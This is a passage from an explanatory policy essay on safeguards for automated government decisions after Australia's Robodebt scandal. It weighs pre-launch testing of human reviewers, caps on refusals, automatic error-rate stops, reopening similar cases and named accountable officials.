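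In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle, and promised a comprehensive legal framework. It then consulted the public for two months, according to Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024). By late 2026 Australia had replaced its administrative appeals tribunal but had enacted neither the framework nor the audit body:

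- In January 2026 the information commissioner's office published a check of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed on their websites that they did so.
- In July the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework.
- In August Parliament passed a law on disability support, as NDIS (2026) confirms. As introduced, the bill let computers make "evaluative determinations", which involve discretion or judgement. Santow and Sacher (2026) had criticised it for having few safeguards.
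- In September an independent MP, Kate Chaney, introduced a bill to carry out both recommendations. It would require risk assessments, explanations, a public register and a human override for high-risk systems, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a site that tracks legislation and lists the bill as still before Parliament.

In October the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the health department had complied with neither recommendation. The Ombudsman wants a law that lets officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The government has offered a narrower power to do so in exceptional circumstances from January 2027, but Chaney objects in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* that it covers only "clearly incorrect" cases. The Senate had passed its own override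 bill by July, but Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that a Senate committee was still calling for such a law at the end of November.

### Proof before launch

Ben Green's proposal for testing oversight has two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show by experiment that the planned human oversight works. It would then publish the evidence, and the public or its representatives could approve or reject the system before it went live.

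The housing office could give ordinary caseworkers 10,000 old refusals, including 200 that experts know to be wrong, and count how many of the 200 they catch. At six minutes a file, the test takes 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one person's work. A national agency can spare that much time, but it is a lot for a small town. Towns that buy the same software might therefore test it together, though each would still have to test its own reviewers.

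An agency can make the test result look better by packing the test with errors, which makes people more alert, or by giving testers more time than caseworkers will have later. It can also launch a different system from the one it tested. When the Ombudsman questioned the aged-care tool, the department cited 22,000 live trials and more than 200,000 completed assessments. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The Ombudsman didn't test the tool's clinical accuracy, so its error rate remains unknown. A law based on Green's proposal would need to specify which changes require a new test.

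### A limit on volume

If proper review takes six minutes and an office has 400 reviewer hours a day, a law could cap the office's refusals at 4,000 a day. Australia's compliance officers faced a similar limit in practice before Robodebt, because they had to read each file before raising a debt.

A different kind of limit restricts how much people may submit. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health restricted each lead researcher to six grant applications a year, after AI had made it easy to submit dozens. A benefits agency can't reasonably ration claims from people who need money, so it would have to limit its own refusals and debt notices and leave approvals unrestricted.

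Under a strict limit, the agency would give up trying to recover most of Robodebt's suspected overpayments, because reviewing them at the old pace would have taken decades. The loss may be smaller than that suggests if officers start with the strongest cases, as they used to.

The obvious way for an office to get round a limit is to declare that review takes two minutes instead of six, which triples the number of refusals it may issue. A regulator could prevent this by allowing a shorter time only after the office shows that its catch rate does not fall. The limit should also count any letter that becomes a decision if nobody answers, as Robodebt's notices did.

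### An automatic stop

According to the Royal Commission, Robodebt's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent at the beginning of 2017. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports 220,439 reviews of recipients under the scheme before then and 928,751 afterwards. So about four fifths of the reviews came after somebody should have stopped the scheme. Ministers were publicly defending it at the time, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to stop such a scheme to them.

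American stock exchanges already halt trading automatically for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. Exchanges can see prices immediately, but an agency has to estimate its error rate from samples, and small samples cause false alarms. Suppose the housing office must stop issuing refusals whenever more than 3% of a monthly sample turn out to be wrong, and its true error rate is a steady 2%. If it samples 300 cases a month, chance alone would trigger a stop about once a year. A sample of 3,000 would almost never cause a false stop, and a real rise to 5% would trigger one straight away.

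During a stop, staff have to decide cases by hand or let them wait. Stopping approvals too would hurt the people the stop is supposed to protect, so it should apply only to refusals and debts. The agency also has an incentive to define errors in its own favor, as the American veterans' appeals board did. Someone outside the agency needs to count the errors, with separate counts for small groups such as the self-employed.

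### Reopening everyone's case

When our claimant wins her appeal because of the old tax record, the office could search for every refusal where the year of the record doesn't match the year of the claim. If it finds 3,000, reviewing them would take 300 hours. For a faulty rule, this is probably the best use of reviewers' time among all these measures, since one appeal helps thousands of people who never appealed. It works less well for a caseworker's bad judgement, which the office can't find by searching its records.

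Michigan did this for its unappealed fraud findings, though only after political pressure, and withdrew most of them. Australia's record on correcting groups of debts is less encouraging. Austaxpolicy's *Ombudsman releases second investigation report* describes a separate fault: the benefits agency unlawfully divided people's wages between fortnights from about 2003 until December 2020, and years later the Ombudsman was still investigating how it handled the affected debts. InnovationAus' *ServicesAus' tech systems made robodebt worse* reports that during the Robodebt refunds, the Ombudsman worried that many people didn't know whether their debts qualified. Corrections that people have to request share the weakness of appeals, so the agency should write to everyone affected and send the money without being asked. Tracing people after 15 years is expensive, and some will turn out to owe more.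 The agency could promise not to collect those extra debts, but that would add to the cost.

An agency that wants to avoid this can concede an appeal quietly, before anyone rules on the fault. Something similar happened with Robodebt in 2017, when Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, decided that the debt calculations had no proper legal basis. The department didn't challenge his decision at the tribunal's higher level, where rulings were public, and continued the scheme for more than two years. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), Carney asks how citizens would discover that automation might be the flaw in their case. To close this loophole, the duty to search for similar cases would have to cover concessions as well as rulings, and the agency would have to publish the reasons.

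### When the reviewer is late

Appeals Centre Europe decides for the user when a platform fails to send the disputed post. A benefits law could similarly treat a claim as approved, at least provisionally, if the agency misses its review deadline. Delay, which now mostly hurts the claimant, would then cost the agency money.

Congress gave people in Eldridge's position something like this in 1983. They can choose to keep receiving disability benefits until a judge decides their case, though they may have to repay the money if they lose. New applicants have no such right. About 136,000 of the disability cases waiting for a hearing in July 2026 were more than 180 days old. Paying each of those people a provisional $1,500 a month (an invented but plausible amount) would cost $204 million a month. Judges award benefits in 48% of the cases they close, so at that rate about $106 million of it would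 go to people who later lose, and the agency would struggle to recover most of that.

A deadline also gives the agency a reason to refuse every doubtful claim on the last day, or to call a file incomplete so that the deadline starts again. Claimants can stall too, by sending their documents late. On a social platform the same default would be dangerous without exceptions, because spammers could contest every removal and win whenever the queue got long enough. The default suits benefits better because the agency knows who the claimants are and can correct a provisional payment later.

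### Who answers for the system?

Elish's 2019 article on moral crumple zones discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators believed a valve was shut because of a light on their panel. The light indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close it. A caseworker who approves a refusal based on an undated income figure is in much the same position. If the claimant loses her home, an inquiry will find the caseworker's name on the file but may not identify who set the caseload.

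Moving review to the system can remove this unfairness but leave nobody to blame. An aged-care assessor who can't change the result shouldn't have to answer for it, but then the older person being assessed has no one else to ask. A named senior official could take formal responsibility for the error threshold, the time allowed per file and the decision to keep the software running. Good candidates may refuse such a job, and an agency could give it to someone too junior to stop anything, who would then be blamed for failures they couldn't prevent. The official therefore needs the power to halt the software without asking permission.

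Reviewers also need some protection. An office could let them mark a file "not properly reviewed", without penalty, when they run out of time. Those files would wait for someone else, and the backlog would make visible a shortage of review time that costs money to fix. Managers could still discourage reviewers from using this option, as some Polish employment offices discouraged overrides. If caseworkers have ninety seconds per file and nobody has ever used the option, an auditor should talk to them without their managers present.
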